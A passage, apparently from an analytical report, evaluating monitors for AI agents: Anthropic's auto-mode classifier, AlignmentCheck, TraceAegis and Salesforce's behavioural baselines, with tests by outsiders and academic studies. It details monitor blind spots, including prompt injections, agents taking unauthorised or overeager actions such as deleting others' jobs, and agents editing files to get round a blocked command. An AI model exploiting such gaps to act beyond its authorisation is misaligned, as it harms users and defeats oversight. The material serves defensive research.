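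Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model rated how harmful each session's actions were and how clearly the user had asked for them. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged.

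### Tests by outsiders

Anthropic commissioned two outside tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment. The classifier's miss rate across Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Anthropic doesn't report whether the changes caused more false alarms.

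Trajectory Labs tested 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. With permission checks switched off, the average success rate was still only 0.09%, or about two successes if each of three models faced all 720 attempts. The models resisted nearly every attack without those checks, so this test provides very little evidence about what auto mode adds.

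*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, used harder cases. Its 128 requests left the target or scope of an action unclear, such as "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system where other people's jobs had similar names. In response, Claude Code attempted 253 actions that changed something. A language model judged whether each action affected only what the user had authorised, and a human check of 50 verdicts confirmed 44.

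| | Harmless actions blocked | Unauthorised actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 actions | 19.8% | 81.0% |
| The 160 that the classifier reviewed | 31.9% | 70.3% |

Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so they stress that these rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%. The false-positive rate is also inflated, because the agent often retried blocked commands one at a time and each refusal was counted separately. The rates are still informative about the design. To know whether a job belongs to the user, the classifier would often need the list of jobs, which is in a tool output it never receives.

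The other 93 actions were file edits, which skipped review, and 51 of these were unauthorised. In the test environment, the records of jobs and stored data were files inside the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting something, it edited the relevant file instead. Unreviewed edits would matter more in a project whose files control live systems than in an ordinary software project, where a bad edit is easy to undo.

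Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, examined code already in the project, which the classifier also can't see. The command "make clean" normally deletes temporary files, but a file called the Makefile determines what it actually deletes. The researchers built 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking command ran a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote something important. They paired each task with a harmless version that had the same request and command but a safe tool.

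Auto mode blocked the necessary command in four of the harmless twins (3.9%). But 62.7% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. The researchers ran the classifier on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and used a different company's model as the agent, so these results reflect auto mode's rules and inputs rather than Anthropic's usual classifier.

An alternative, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the project. It then gives a language model a short report of what changed, and undoes the changes if the model rejects them. When Caper replaced the classifier inside Claude Code, the share of dangerous tasks that caused harm fell to 6.9%, and the share of harmless tasks wrongly blocked fell to 2.0%.

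The researchers also tested how much the conversation helps without such a report. Given only the command, their approver blocked 52.0% of the harmless twins, and 44.1% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. With the full conversation, harm fell to 17.6%, but the approver blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. The conversation apparently made the model more suspicious without giving it the fact that distinguished the twins. Adding the report to the conversation reduced these wrong blocks to 1.0%. The test favours Caper, because its creators designed the tasks around hidden changes to files. Caper also can't undo anything that leaves the machine, so the researchers disabled the network.

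According to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger later found a way past auto mode. Anthropic says that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Some customers do this, including an engineer at Gusto who told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode and checks each tool call by hand when he works on the company's live infrastructure.

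### AlignmentCheck: a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning

Meta had released a similar check almost a year earlier. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of open-source guards for agents, including Prompt Guard 2, one of the detectors Liu tested, and an experimental monitor called AlignmentCheck. After each step, AlignmentCheck uses a language model to check whether the agent's latest action serves the user's goal, given the agent's earlier steps.

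Like auto mode's classifier, AlignmentCheck doesn't receive tool outputs, because an injection there could manipulate it too. But it does read the agent's reasoning, which the classifier doesn't. Meta's researchers argue that a hijacked agent often reveals the hijacking in its reasoning, for example by writing that it is transferring money because a website told it to. Anthropic worries that the same text could persuade the monitor. Anthropic's experiment doesn't settle this, because it added the agent's text and the tool outputs together, and either could have made the classifier worse.

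On Meta's own benchmark of 300 harmless and 300 malicious scenarios, AlignmentCheck caught over 80% of attacks with either of two large models, and its false-positive rate was below 4%. With the better of the two, Llama 4 Maverick, it caught over 83% of attacks and flagged 2.5% of the harmless scenarios. Smaller models produced many more false positives.

The false-positive rate was higher on recorded traces from AgentDojo. With Llama 4 Maverick, AlignmentCheck reduced the share of successful attacks from 17.6% to 2.9%, but the share of tasks completed fell from 47.7% to 43.1%. The researchers counted a completed harmless task as failed if AlignmentCheck flagged any step, so AlignmentCheck must have wrongly flagged about one in ten of these tasks. One likely reason the rate was higher than 2.5% is that a task with several steps gives the monitor several chances to make a mistake.

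AlignmentCheck would probably miss most overeager actions. Its instructions are to flag only actions clearly unrelated to the user's goal, and to let an action pass when in doubt. That is reasonable for catching an agent that starts listing apartments when the user asked it to buy Halloween costumes. But deleting a colleague's branches is related to cleaning up branches, so it would pass under these instructions.

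## From Unix system calls to TraceAegis: learning normal sequences of actions

Auto mode and AlignmentCheck compare an agent's action with the user's request, whereas a behavioural baseline compares it with the agent's past traces. Security researchers have built such baselines for about forty years, first for people, then for programs and now for agents. The method worked well on programs because they repeat the same steps, but agents choose their own steps and so may not repeat them.

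### From user profiles to system calls

Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987) assumes that someone who breaks into a computer will use it abnormally. Her model keeps a profile of each user, with measures such as how often the person logs in and how much processor time their programs take. It flags a new value that lies too many standard deviations from the past average. Denning also suggested recording how often one command follows another and flagging unlikely transitions.

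Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, applied the idea to programs instead of people. They recorded system calls, the requests a running program makes to the operating system, for example to open or read a file. A program needs system calls to do any damage. The researchers monitored programs that run with an administrator's powers, mainly sendmail, which delivers email.

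Their algorithm slides a short window along a normal run and records which calls follow which, and at what distance. Take this run of eight calls:

open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

With a window of four calls, the algorithm looks up to three calls ahead. It records that "open" can have "read" or "getrlimit" one place after it, "mmap" two places after it, and "mmap" or "close" three places after it. It does the same for every other call. To check a new run, it slides the same window along and counts the combinations that are missing from the database. For a run of *L* calls and a lookahead of *k*, the number of combinations to check is

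*k* × (*L* − (*k* + 1)/2)

which is 18 here. If an intrusion changes the fourth call from "mmap" to "open", four of the 18 combinations are new, or 22%. One changed call thus produces several mismatches, which makes it easier to notice.

To build the database for sendmail, the researchers sent 112 messages designed to cover its normal uses, such as long messages, forwarded mail and bounced mail. These produced over 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 database entries with a window of six calls. Almost all the entries appeared within the first 3,000 calls.

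They then ran attacks on sendmail and on lpr, the Unix printing program. With a window of six, the typical runs they reported gave these results:

| Event | Mismatches | Share of combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Attack that adds text to a protected file | 95 | 4.1% |
| Attack that overwrites part of sendmail with an overlong log message (four runs) | 137–470 | 1.5–4.2% |
| Attack through an email address that unpacks files | 24 | 0.3% |
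| Attack that uses lpr to replace a file | 12 | 1.4% |
| Two failed attacks on a patched system | 36 and 157 | 0.4% and 1.7% |
| Two accounts that forward mail to each other in a loop (no attack) | 58 | 1.8% |

Every attack stood out from normal mail, but so did the forwarding loop, a configuration mistake that produced more mismatches than two of the successful attacks.

The experiment gives no false-positive rate, because whenever a normal message produced a mismatch, the researchers added the new pattern to the database, and they continued until normal mail produced none. They expected the method to miss some attacks that don't make sendmail do anything unusual, such as logging in with someone else's password or grabbing a file in the moment before a program restricts access to it. The method also ignores the arguments of each call, such as which file a program opens.

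### One false alarm in a hundred print jobs

Two years later, the same group measured false alarms on computers in everyday use. In *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998) recorded 2,766 lpr print jobs on 77 machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology over two weeks.

They changed the method slightly. The database now held exact sequences of ten calls, and the detector measured how far a new sequence was from the nearest normal one. If *d*(*i*, *j*) is the number of positions in which sequences *i* and *j* differ, the score of a new sequence *i* is

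*d*min(*i*) = the smallest *d*(*i*, *j*) over all normal sequences *j*

A sequence that differs from a normal one in a single position scores 1, and one that differs in every position from every normal sequence scores 10. The detector raises an alarm only if the score reaches a threshold, so it can tolerate small variations that are missing from the database.

The researchers set the threshold just low enough to catch the one attack on lpr they had. With a database built from 700 randomly chosen jobs, the detector raised about one false alarm per 100 jobs, or two a day across the laboratory. Doubling the number of training jobs halved the rate. Training on the earliest 700 jobs, as a real installation would, produced only six false alarms in the remaining 2,066 jobs.

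Three of those six came from machines that lacked a file that lpr uses to contact the printing service. The jobs probably never printed, so Hofmeyr and colleagues argue that an administrator would want to know about them. The other three came from people printing a file through a link to it, which is unusual but harmless.

The group also recorded lpr at the University of New Mexico. Both sites ran the same program and operating system, but the MIT database held 876 sequences and the New Mexico database held 569. When the researchers compared shorter sequences, only 141 appeared in both databases, which was 29% of those from MIT and 40% of those from New Mexico. The researchers could detect the attack with either database, but a baseline from one site would probably have raised many false alarms at the other, because it would have lacked many of the sequences that were normal there.

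These rates come from one program and one attack. A threshold set to catch subtler attacks as well might have raised more alarms.

### The same method on an agent's tool calls

The method carries over directly to agents, with tool calls in place of system calls. Suppose a company's support agent has left two normal traces:

search, read, read, reply

search, read, reply

With a window of two, the baseline contains three pairs: search–read, read–read and read–reply. Now an injected instruction makes the agent export a customer list:

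search, read, export, reply

Of this trace's three pairs, search–read is familiar, but read–export and export–reply are new. The detector counts those two as mismatches and flags the trace.

The next day, a customer asks for the shop's opening hours. The search result already contains the answer, so the agent doesn't need to open a document:

search, reply

The only pair in this harmless trace is new, so its share of mismatches is 100%, compared with 67% for the attack. Any threshold on that share that catches the attack therefore also raises a false alarm here. Hofmeyr's distance measure gives both traces the same score, because every new pair in them differs from its nearest normal pair in exactly one position. Counting mismatches would separate them, since the attack has two and the harmless trace one, but long harmless traces can easily contain two new pairs.

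Longer windows catch attacks that rearrange familiar steps, but they also make more harmless traces look new. If the agent reads three documents before replying, the trace contains no new pairs, so a window of two lets it through. A window of three flags it because the baseline contains no run of three reads.

More training data would fix the search–reply error, but whether it would fix enough such errors depends on how soon the agent stops producing new sequences. Forrest and colleagues expected most programs to stop quickly because their code doesn't change and makes its system calls at fixed places. Only an agent's loop is fixed code, and its language model may choose different steps when it gets the same request again. Hofmeyr and colleagues preferred monitoring programs to monitoring users because users do a wider variety of things and change their habits. A general-purpose agent is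 more like a user than like sendmail in this respect.

### How TraceAegis builds its baseline

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector designed to cope with some of this variety. The detector learns the order of an agent's steps and the circumstances in which each step makes sense. (Jiahao Liu is not the Liu who tested the fifteen prompt-injection detectors.) The team works at the National University of Singapore and Ant Group, a Chinese technology company.

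TraceAegis reads tool calls and tool outputs from a gateway, a program between the agent and its tools that logs the traffic. It doesn't need the user's prompt or the agent's reasoning, which a company may be unable to get from an agent someone else built.

The researchers' main example is an agent that directs patients to hospital departments. It fetches a list of valid symptom keywords, asks a triage tool which departments suit the patient's symptoms, and gets a checklist from each department. A patient with ankle pain and anxiety might produce this trace:

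keywords, triage, orthopaedics, psychiatry

Another patient with the same complaints might produce the same trace with the two departments swapped. The order makes no difference to the patient, but a simple sequence baseline would treat the swapped trace as new. With 18 departments, there are 306 ordered pairs of different departments, and the baseline would need an example of each.

TraceAegis removes this variation by arranging the tools in a hierarchy. Each tool's provisional level is the earliest position where it appears in any normal trace. The keyword tool always comes first, so it gets level 1, and the triage tool gets level 2. If the only trace has orthopaedics before psychiatry, they get levels 3 and 4. Once a trace with the opposite order arrives, psychiatry also moves up to level 3. Whenever a tool moves, the algorithm rechecks every trace that contains it and moves other tools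 if necessary, until nothing changes.

It then splits each trace into execution units, which contain one tool from each level. The trace above becomes two units:

keywords, triage, orthopaedics

keywords, triage, psychiatry

Eighteen such units cover every combination of departments in every order. Unlike the windows in Forrest's method, each unit preserves the whole path from the start of the task to a particular result.

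Next, TraceAegis derives behavioural rules from the contents of the calls. For each unit, a language model names the main behaviour, such as "go to orthopaedics", and extracts a set of conditions from each tool call. One patient's trace might give the rule that knee pain leads to orthopaedics, and another's that arm pain does. A second prompt merges rules from units with the same sequence of tools, giving

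{knee pain, arm pain} → orthopaedics

The prompt instructs the model to keep conditions that appear in most of the examples and drop outliers. This keeps odd traces from distorting the rule, but it could also remove a rare symptom that correctly leads to that department.

### How it checks a new trace

A new trace has to pass a structural check and then a semantic one. TraceAegis first splits the trace into units using the learned hierarchy. If any unit is new or its tools are in the wrong order, TraceAegis flags the trace as a structural anomaly and skips the semantic check.

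If all the units are familiar, a language model compares the conditions in the new trace with the learned rule. For example, an agent may send a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department through an ordinary sequence of calls. The trace passes the structural check, but foot pain doesn't match the symptoms that normally lead there, so TraceAegis flags a semantic anomaly.

The comparison is lenient. "Chest discomfort" can match "chest pain", and a set of conditions passes if at least one item matches, even if it contains extra items. This reduces false alarms, but a patient with arm pain and chest pain could be sent only to orthopaedics without an alarm, because the arm pain matches the rule.

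The language model here examines only traces that have passed the structural check, and either check can raise an alarm alone. Unlike the second stage of Anthropic's cascades, the model can't cancel the first check's false alarms, so the false alarms from both checks add up. If the structural check flagged 1% of harmless traces and the semantic check flagged 3% of the rest, together they would flag almost 4%.

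The hierarchy also wouldn't stop TraceAegis from flagging the support agent's search–reply trace. Search, read and reply would have levels 1, 2 and 3, and repeated reads would no longer matter. But the baseline contains no unit that goes straight from search to reply, so TraceAegis would flag the trace before the language model could judge whether it made sense.

### Results on two simulated agents

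Liu and colleagues built their own benchmark around the hospital agent and an agent that submits purchase requests at a car manufacturer. It contains 1,300 normal traces and 300 abnormal ones for each agent. Normal traces average 4.7 tool calls for the hospital agent and 9.0 for the purchasing agent.

The researchers produced all the abnormal traces themselves, by giving the agents bad requests or altering what the tools returned. For each agent, 150 traces contain a sequence of calls that doesn't occur in normal use, such as a search of the disk for sensitive files. The other 150 follow a normal sequence but with the wrong content. In one trace, the triage tool sends a patient with back pain to psychiatry. In another, the user tells the purchasing agent to order an audit service through the equipment division.

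They ran TraceAegis with several language models and compared it with the same models judging traces without it. They report precision and accuracy but no false-positive rate. Their figures fit a test set of 300 normal and 300 abnormal traces per agent, which gives these results for four of the five models:

| Model | Hospital: anomalies caught | Hospital: normal traces flagged | Procurement: anomalies caught | Procurement: normal traces flagged |
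|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 78% | 5% | 76% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with TraceAegis | 96% | 3% | 93% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B alone | 78% | 2% | 49% | 2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B with TraceAegis | 97% | 8% | 93% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash alone | 58% | 16% | 39% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash with TraceAegis | 94% | 16% | 86% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B alone | 76% | 52% | 35% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B with TraceAegis | 93% | 36% | 71% | 22% |

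TraceAegis caught more anomalies with every model, but it often raised more false alarms too. With GPT-OSS-120B, it flagged about four times as many normal hospital traces as the model did alone. Liu and colleagues don't explain what examples the unaided models received. If those models had never seen a normal trace, part of the improvement in detection may come from having any baseline at all, rather than from the way TraceAegis builds one.

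Most of the false alarms seem to come from the semantic check. The structural check is ordinary code, so it should flag the same normal traces whichever language model is in use. In procurement, TraceAegis flagged only 1% of normal traces with Gemini, so the structural check can account for at most 1 percentage point of the 22% flagged with Gemma. The structural check also caught many abnormal traces. TraceAegis detected all 150 procurement traces with unfamiliar sequences with every model, but between 64 and 130 of the 150 with familiar sequences and the wrong content, depending on the model.

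When the researchers removed the hierarchy and kept the rules, the false-positive rate for the hospital agent with DeepSeek rose from 3% to about 49%. Without execution units, the language model had to summarise whole traces, and it combined visits to gynaecology, gastroenterology and oncology into one muddled rule. Removing the rules and keeping the hierarchy raised the rate to only about 10%. Splitting traces into units is therefore the part of the design with the strongest evidence.

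The detection rates overstate how well TraceAegis works, because half the abnormal traces contain sequences that don't occur in normal use, and its structural check is designed to find such sequences. The two agents also behave unusually regularly. The hospital agent follows a fixed workflow, so its traces are more like a conventional program's than a coding agent's.

Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis on a system that a technology company uses to find security flaws in code. The system normally works in five stages, which are gathering context, preprocessing, analysing the code, checking it at runtime and writing a report. The company's internal testers hid instructions in a configuration file that made the agent write its report before the runtime check. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 anomalies of this general kind. That is a detection rate of 94.3%, though the researchers call it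 accuracy. They don't report how many of the company's normal traces TraceAegis flagged.

Two detectors from 2026 did much worse on other traces. At a 5% false-positive rate, Shavit's behavioural baselines missed most injected calls, and the detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested flagged 19% of harmless traces. Each study used different agents and attacks, so the results don't show which method is better. But they suggest that the 3% to 7% TraceAegis achieved with DeepSeek may not hold for agents that behave less regularly.

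### Sommer and Paxson's objections

By 2010, researchers had published many machine-learning detectors for attacks on computer networks, but few organisations used them. In *Outside the Closed World*, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson (2010) tried to explain why machine learning had succeeded at tasks like recommending products but not at detecting these attacks. Not all of their reasons apply equally to AI agents.

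One reason was the harm that errors can do. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses very little, but a false alarm about an intrusion takes up an analyst's time, and a missed intrusion can be disastrous. For an agent, how much a false alarm matters depends on what happens next. Claude Code's auto mode usually makes the agent try something else, and a user who is present can settle a doubtful case in seconds. TraceAegis flags traces for someone to investigate. If it flagged 7% of normal traces from an agent that handles 1,000 purchase requests a day, someone would have to read about 70 harmless traces daily, each with around nine tool calls. The objection is therefore still strong for agents that work unattended.

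Sommer and Paxson also pointed out that normal network traffic varies enormously, even over short periods. Agents that choose their own steps have the same problem, because their actions vary with the users' requests, the tool outputs and the model's own decisions. A sequence baseline would probably have flagged Codex's repeated download attempts in the Sophos example, although they were apparently harmless.

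Companies can measure this variation before they rely on a baseline. Forrest and Hofmeyr plotted the number of distinct sequences against the amount of activity recorded, and the curves flattened. A company could do the same with its agent's traces, or build a baseline from one month and measure what share of the next month's harmless traces contain a new unit. That share is the structural check's false-positive rate, and measuring it doesn't require any attacks. For the purchasing agent, the curve would probably flatten within weeks. For a coding agent that writes its own commands, it might never flatten unless the baseline groups similar commands, and coarse groups can hide an attack.

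Poor test data was another obstacle. Researchers in 2010 relied heavily on a few public datasets of simulated traffic that were about ten years old, because real traffic contains private information that companies are reluctant to share. Agent traces are at least as sensitive, since they can include whole emails and customer records. TraceAegis's benchmark is new, but it is also simulated. Its abnormal hospital traces average 3.4 calls when the sequence is unfamiliar and 6.6 when the content is wrong, compared with 4.7 for normal traces, so a detector could score better than chance by counting calls.

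Agent developers have one advantage over network operators because they can run an agent on thousands of test requests and record everything it does. This produces plenty of harmless traces, but only for requests the developers thought of. The false alarms at MIT came from events such as a missing file and an unusual way of printing, which a test designer could easily have overlooked.

Sommer and Paxson's remaining objection was that an anomaly is not necessarily an attack, so even when a detector correctly flags something unusual, an analyst may still have to work out what it means. TraceAegis helps with this for semantic anomalies, because the language model outputs a reason for each mismatch, for example that back pain doesn't normally lead to psychiatry. The reviewer still can't tell from the reason whether an attacker altered the triage tool or the tool made a mistake. Either problem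 is worth fixing, but only tampering calls for a security investigation. For structural anomalies, the reviewer learns only that a sequence is new.

An attack can also look normal, as the fraudulent £60 refund did. If an injected instruction makes the support agent send a customer's details to a stranger in an ordinary reply, the trace is still search, read, reply. TraceAegis reads the arguments of each call, so it could catch this if its rules covered who normally receives replies. But it prompts the language model to keep only the conditions relevant to the main behaviour, and the model might well omit the recipient's address.

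## Salesforce's baselines for 12,000 customer-built agents

TraceAegis built its baselines from the contents of a few agents' tool calls. The security team at Salesforce, which sells software for managing sales and customer service, monitors thousands of customer-built agents without reading their prompts. Matt Rittinghouse and Millie Huang from the team described its monitoring system in March 2026 at the *[un]prompted Conference*, a meeting of security practitioners in San Francisco. They reported in *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts* (2026) that the system reduces 1.8 million prompts a day to fewer than 30 alerts.

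A longer summary of the talk, also titled *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, explains the method. An outsider compiled it from the transcript. It gives both speakers the surname Rittinghouse, apparently by mistake, so other small details may be wrong too.

### Why the team monitors actions

Customers build these agents on Agentforce, Salesforce's agent platform. The team monitors about 55,000 customer organisations, where more than 12,000 different agents are active each day. An active agent receives about 150 prompts a day on average.

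The team monitors actions instead of text for three reasons. The prompts are the customers' data, so reading them would breach the customers' privacy. Customers also give their agents different instructions and tools, so Salesforce can't write one set of rules for all the agents. Finally, the team argues that filters on prompts and responses miss what happens in between. A harmless-looking prompt can lead an agent to read data the user has no right to see.

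Some attackers exploit flaws in the platform, such as badly set permissions. Others misuse an agent's legitimate abilities, so that every step is authorised but the result is harmful, as with the fraudulent refund in the first section. The team designed the system mainly to catch this misuse.

The argument about filters applies only to filters that don't receive tool calls. Claude Code's auto mode checks the user's request and the tool calls together, so the argument doesn't apply to it. Privacy is the stronger reason for leaving the prompts out.

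Software can still process the prompts even if the security team doesn't read them. Salesforce's *Secure Agentforce with Trusted Services* lists toxicity detection among the platform's built-in protections. *When AI Agents Go Rogue* (Huang, 2026) describes a proof of concept that analysed system logs along with automatic scores for toxicity and prompt injection. A security team can use such scores to learn something about a prompt without anyone reading it, but it is unclear whether the production system uses them.

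### What the baseline measures

The baseline requires records that link each action to a user and an agent. Salesforce's early logs showed what happened but not which user or agent caused it, so the team couldn't distinguish a busy user from a hijacked agent. Salesforce advises other companies to involve their engineers early so that the logs contain these links from the start.

For each session, the system measures how often the agent queried the database and what share of the available data it read. It also measures how sensitive the data was, based on how rarely agents read a given field, whether Salesforce marks the field as personal data, and whether this agent has read it before. For example, a shop's agent might answer questions about deliveries and normally read one customer's address per session. If it read 5,000 customers' dates of birth in one session, both the amount and the sensitivity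 of the data would stand out.

The system scores each measure by its distance from the past average, in standard deviations:

*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*

Here *x* is the new value, *μ* is the average of past values and *σ* is their standard deviation. The system updates *μ* and *σ* every day. The method is much like Denning's 1987 model, and nothing in the accounts of the talk suggests that it uses the order of an agent's steps, as TraceAegis does.

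The team built a score for query complexity because it expected thieves to write complicated database queries. But the agents write the queries, so the score mostly reflected how a customer had designed its agent, and the team dropped it. *[un]prompted March 2026 Talks*, a list based on the conference agenda, still names query complexity as one of the system's two main baselines.

The team said simple counts gave better signals, but it is unclear how they established this, because they were still working out which past alerts had been correct. Taking all the measures from a single database table instead of combining several was a more certain gain, and cut the model's retraining time to a third.

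### Comparing users, agents and organisations

The system compares each session with the past behaviour of the user, the agent and the organisation. These comparisons can give different answers, as three invented cases show:

| Event | For this user | For this agent | For this organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief logs in as a salesperson and has a reporting agent export the customer list, as managers often do | Unusual | Normal | Normal |
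| An injected instruction makes the delivery agent read dates of birth, which the personnel department's agent reads daily | Unusual | Unusual | Normal |
| An auditor has an agent read every invoice for the first annual audit | Unusual | Unusual | Unusual |

The system combines the scores from the three levels into one alert priority, but the team hasn't published the formula. The idea is that a chance deviation at one level usually won't be matched at the others. *Behavioral Anomaly Detection for Agents*, from the same website as the summary of the talk, claims that a deviation at all three levels is "statistically near-impossible by chance".

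That would be roughly true if the levels were independent. If each one wrongly flagged 1% of harmless sessions, all three would flag about one harmless session in a million. But all three comparisons use the same session, so a single large export raises every score. In an organisation with only one agent, the agent's baseline and the organisation's also come from the same data. If the errors always coincided, the system would wrongly flag 10,000 harmless sessions in a million, so the true figure is somewhere between one and 10,000.

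A system that raised an alert only when all three levels deviated would also miss some cases, such as the thief in the table, and it would flag the auditor. Adding the scores together is more flexible, because a very large deviation at one level can then be enough to raise an alert.

The team reports fewer false alarms when it compares agents with their own past than when it compares only users, though it gives no rates. However, it expects many false alarms during a new agent's first 14 days and advises security departments to plan for them, so that analysts don't lose trust in the system on the first day.

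*Behavioral Anomaly Detection for Agents* notes that no published study has determined the best length for the baseline period. Fourteen daily totals give only a rough standard deviation. Even if the totals were independent and followed a bell curve, the true value could be almost 30% below the estimate or about 60% above it. Two weeks may also not include a month-end or quarter-end, when many businesses are busiest. If a customer gives an agent too much access from the start, its excessive reading will count as normal in the baseline.

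Comparing agents with each other could help with new ones, which have no past behaviour of their own. Huang's proof of concept used k-means clustering, which sorts items into groups around shared averages, to find agents that behaved unlike the rest. A new agent could still resemble an existing group.

### From a log entry to an alert

Neither account of the talk works through a real alert. Salesforce's *Forensic Behavioral Analysis*, a guide for customers who want to analyse their own logs, gives an invented example that uses the same kind of score. The example involves an employee rather than an agent, but the guide recommends the approach for both.

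Emma Martin normally views about 99 rows of data a day, with a standard deviation of 36.44. Early on 2 March, her account opens lists of her own accounts, contacts and sales opportunities. These come to 111 rows, which is an ordinary day's work. At 14:31, the account starts opening company-wide lists, most of them 250 rows long, including customer support cases that she has never viewed before. Her total for the day reaches 4,151 rows, so

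*z* = (4,151 − 99) / 36.44 ≈ 111

Four detectors respond with risk scores out of 10: 10 for the number of rows, 8 for the switch from her own lists to company-wide ones, 8 for a burst of 11 requests in 58 seconds, and 7 for the first access to support cases. The guide recommends merging findings like these into one alert and using a weighted sum of their scores as the overall score. With equal weights that add up to 1, the result is 8.25. Martin turns out to be leaving for another company and planning to take the data with her.

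The Agentforce system sends the measurements behind an alert as structured data to a language model, which explains in plain English what was unusual. The team chose a simple distance-based algorithm because the language model can explain it correctly, accepting that a more complex one might have been more accurate.

The system builds its baselines overnight and scores sessions in batches, so it takes 12 to 24 hours to detect anything. A thief who copies a customer list in one minute will have had it for at least half a day before the alert. The team plans to keep the baselines in fast memory and score sessions as they run. Eventually, it wants the system to end a session or revoke its access automatically if the score is "statistically impossible".

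That threshold would be risky for rare but legitimate work. Business activity doesn't follow a bell curve, so legitimate work can produce a *z* of 111, which would never occur by chance on a bell curve. An agent that reads 99 rows on most days and 4,151 for an annual report would get the same score as Martin. The team intends to test automatic blocking in a joint exercise between attackers and defenders before offering it to customers.

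### Unusual, but perhaps requested

Suppose an alert shows that a furniture company's agent read 4,151 customer records instead of its usual 99. The agent may have been following an employee's request to warn every buyer about a faulty chair, or an injected instruction to collect the addresses for a stranger. If it has only read the records so far, the measurements are the same in both cases. The language model that explains the alert can't distinguish them either, because it receives the measurements but not the request.

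Salesforce warns in its guide for customers that a company's alerts "will be too ambiguous to be useful" if it can't distinguish an employee who is stealing data from one who is exporting it for work. Agentforce partly solves this problem because its explanations are meant for customers as well as security specialists. The furniture company can ask the employee about the recall, which Salesforce's analysts can't easily do. Asking is practical with so few alerts a day across all customers, but it is less reliable if the employee is stealing data.

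Small thefts, like the fraudulent £60 refund, may not raise an alert. If an injected instruction makes the delivery agent look up one other customer's address, the agent reads the same field as usual in only one extra record.

Datadog's *Profiling coding agents via tool calls*, a conference abstract from a company that sells monitoring software, gives some idea of how often misbehaviour looks normal. The researchers recorded 656 runs of agents based on Claude models and analysed only the number, order and variety of tool calls. On well-defined tasks, every run they flagged had gone wrong. On vague tasks the method stopped working, and 30% of the misaligned runs looked completely normal until the researchers compared the agents' outputs. The abstract doesn't give the number of flagged runs, so the perfect precision may rest on a small sample. Salesforce measures data access rather than tool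 calls, so the share of attacks its baselines miss could be higher or lower than 30%.

### What fewer than 30 alerts a day measures

The "signal-to-noise ratio" of about 60,000 to 1 in the talk's summary is actually the ratio of prompts (1.8 million) to alerts (30). Calculating a signal-to-noise ratio would require knowing which alerts were real.

A workload of up to 30 alerts a day is manageable. If an analyst needs half an hour for each alert, 30 alerts take 15 hours, or about two people's working day. At most 0.25% of active agents have an alert on a given day, and fewer if some agents have several. Over a year, there could still be as many as 10,950 alerts, or almost one for every agent active on a typical day.

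But the workload is partly a choice. In the discussion after the talk, the speakers recommended adjusting the measures and the detection logic until they produce the desired number of alerts. Any scoring system can meet such a target if its threshold is high enough, and so could a program that picked 29 sessions at random. The same 29 alerts fit very different situations, as these invented days show:

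| Harmful sessions that day | Harmful sessions caught | False alarms | Precision | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 29 | 0% | Undefined |
| 30 | 27 | 2 | 93% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 27 | 2 | 93% | 2.7% |

The figure means there are fewer than 30 false alarms a day, but it can't be converted into a false-positive rate because the team hasn't published how many sessions the system scores. It is also unclear whether the figure includes alerts from agents in their first 14 days.

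As with Anthropic's flag rate, estimating precision would require checking a random sample of alerts. If the team confirmed 40 out of 100, precision would probably be between 30% and 50%. The team was already scoring past alerts with colleagues at the time of the talk, but it gave no results.

Salesforce has published this kind of check for a different system. Levi's *How Salesforce Built an AI Security Agent for Autonomous Threat Triage* describes an agent that sorts several hundred internal security alerts a day. On past cases, it agreed with human analysts about 95% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the cases were harmless. If 95% were, an agent that dismissed every alert would have agreed with the analysts just as often.

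To estimate the detection rate, the team would need incidents it learned of another way, such as from a customer's report, or attacks it planted itself. The planned exercise could supply planted attacks, but a small one would leave a lot of doubt. Even if the system caught all of 30 planted attacks, it could still be missing up to about 10% of similar attacks. The choice of attacks matters as much as their number. The exercise should include thefts of a few records by agents that read such records every day, because the team built its measures to detect bulk exports and unusual fields.

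## Google and Snowflake: two-stage review of agent traces

Salesforce's alerts don't include the user's request, so an analyst can't tell a product recall from a theft. Google and Snowflake, which sells software for storing and analysing business data, each have a language model read the whole trace, including the request. To save money, the model reads only sessions selected by a cheaper check, much as Anthropic's cascades do with single exchanges. Both companies are turning these systems into products, and neither gives a detection or false-positive rate in its descriptions.

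### What Google's system reads

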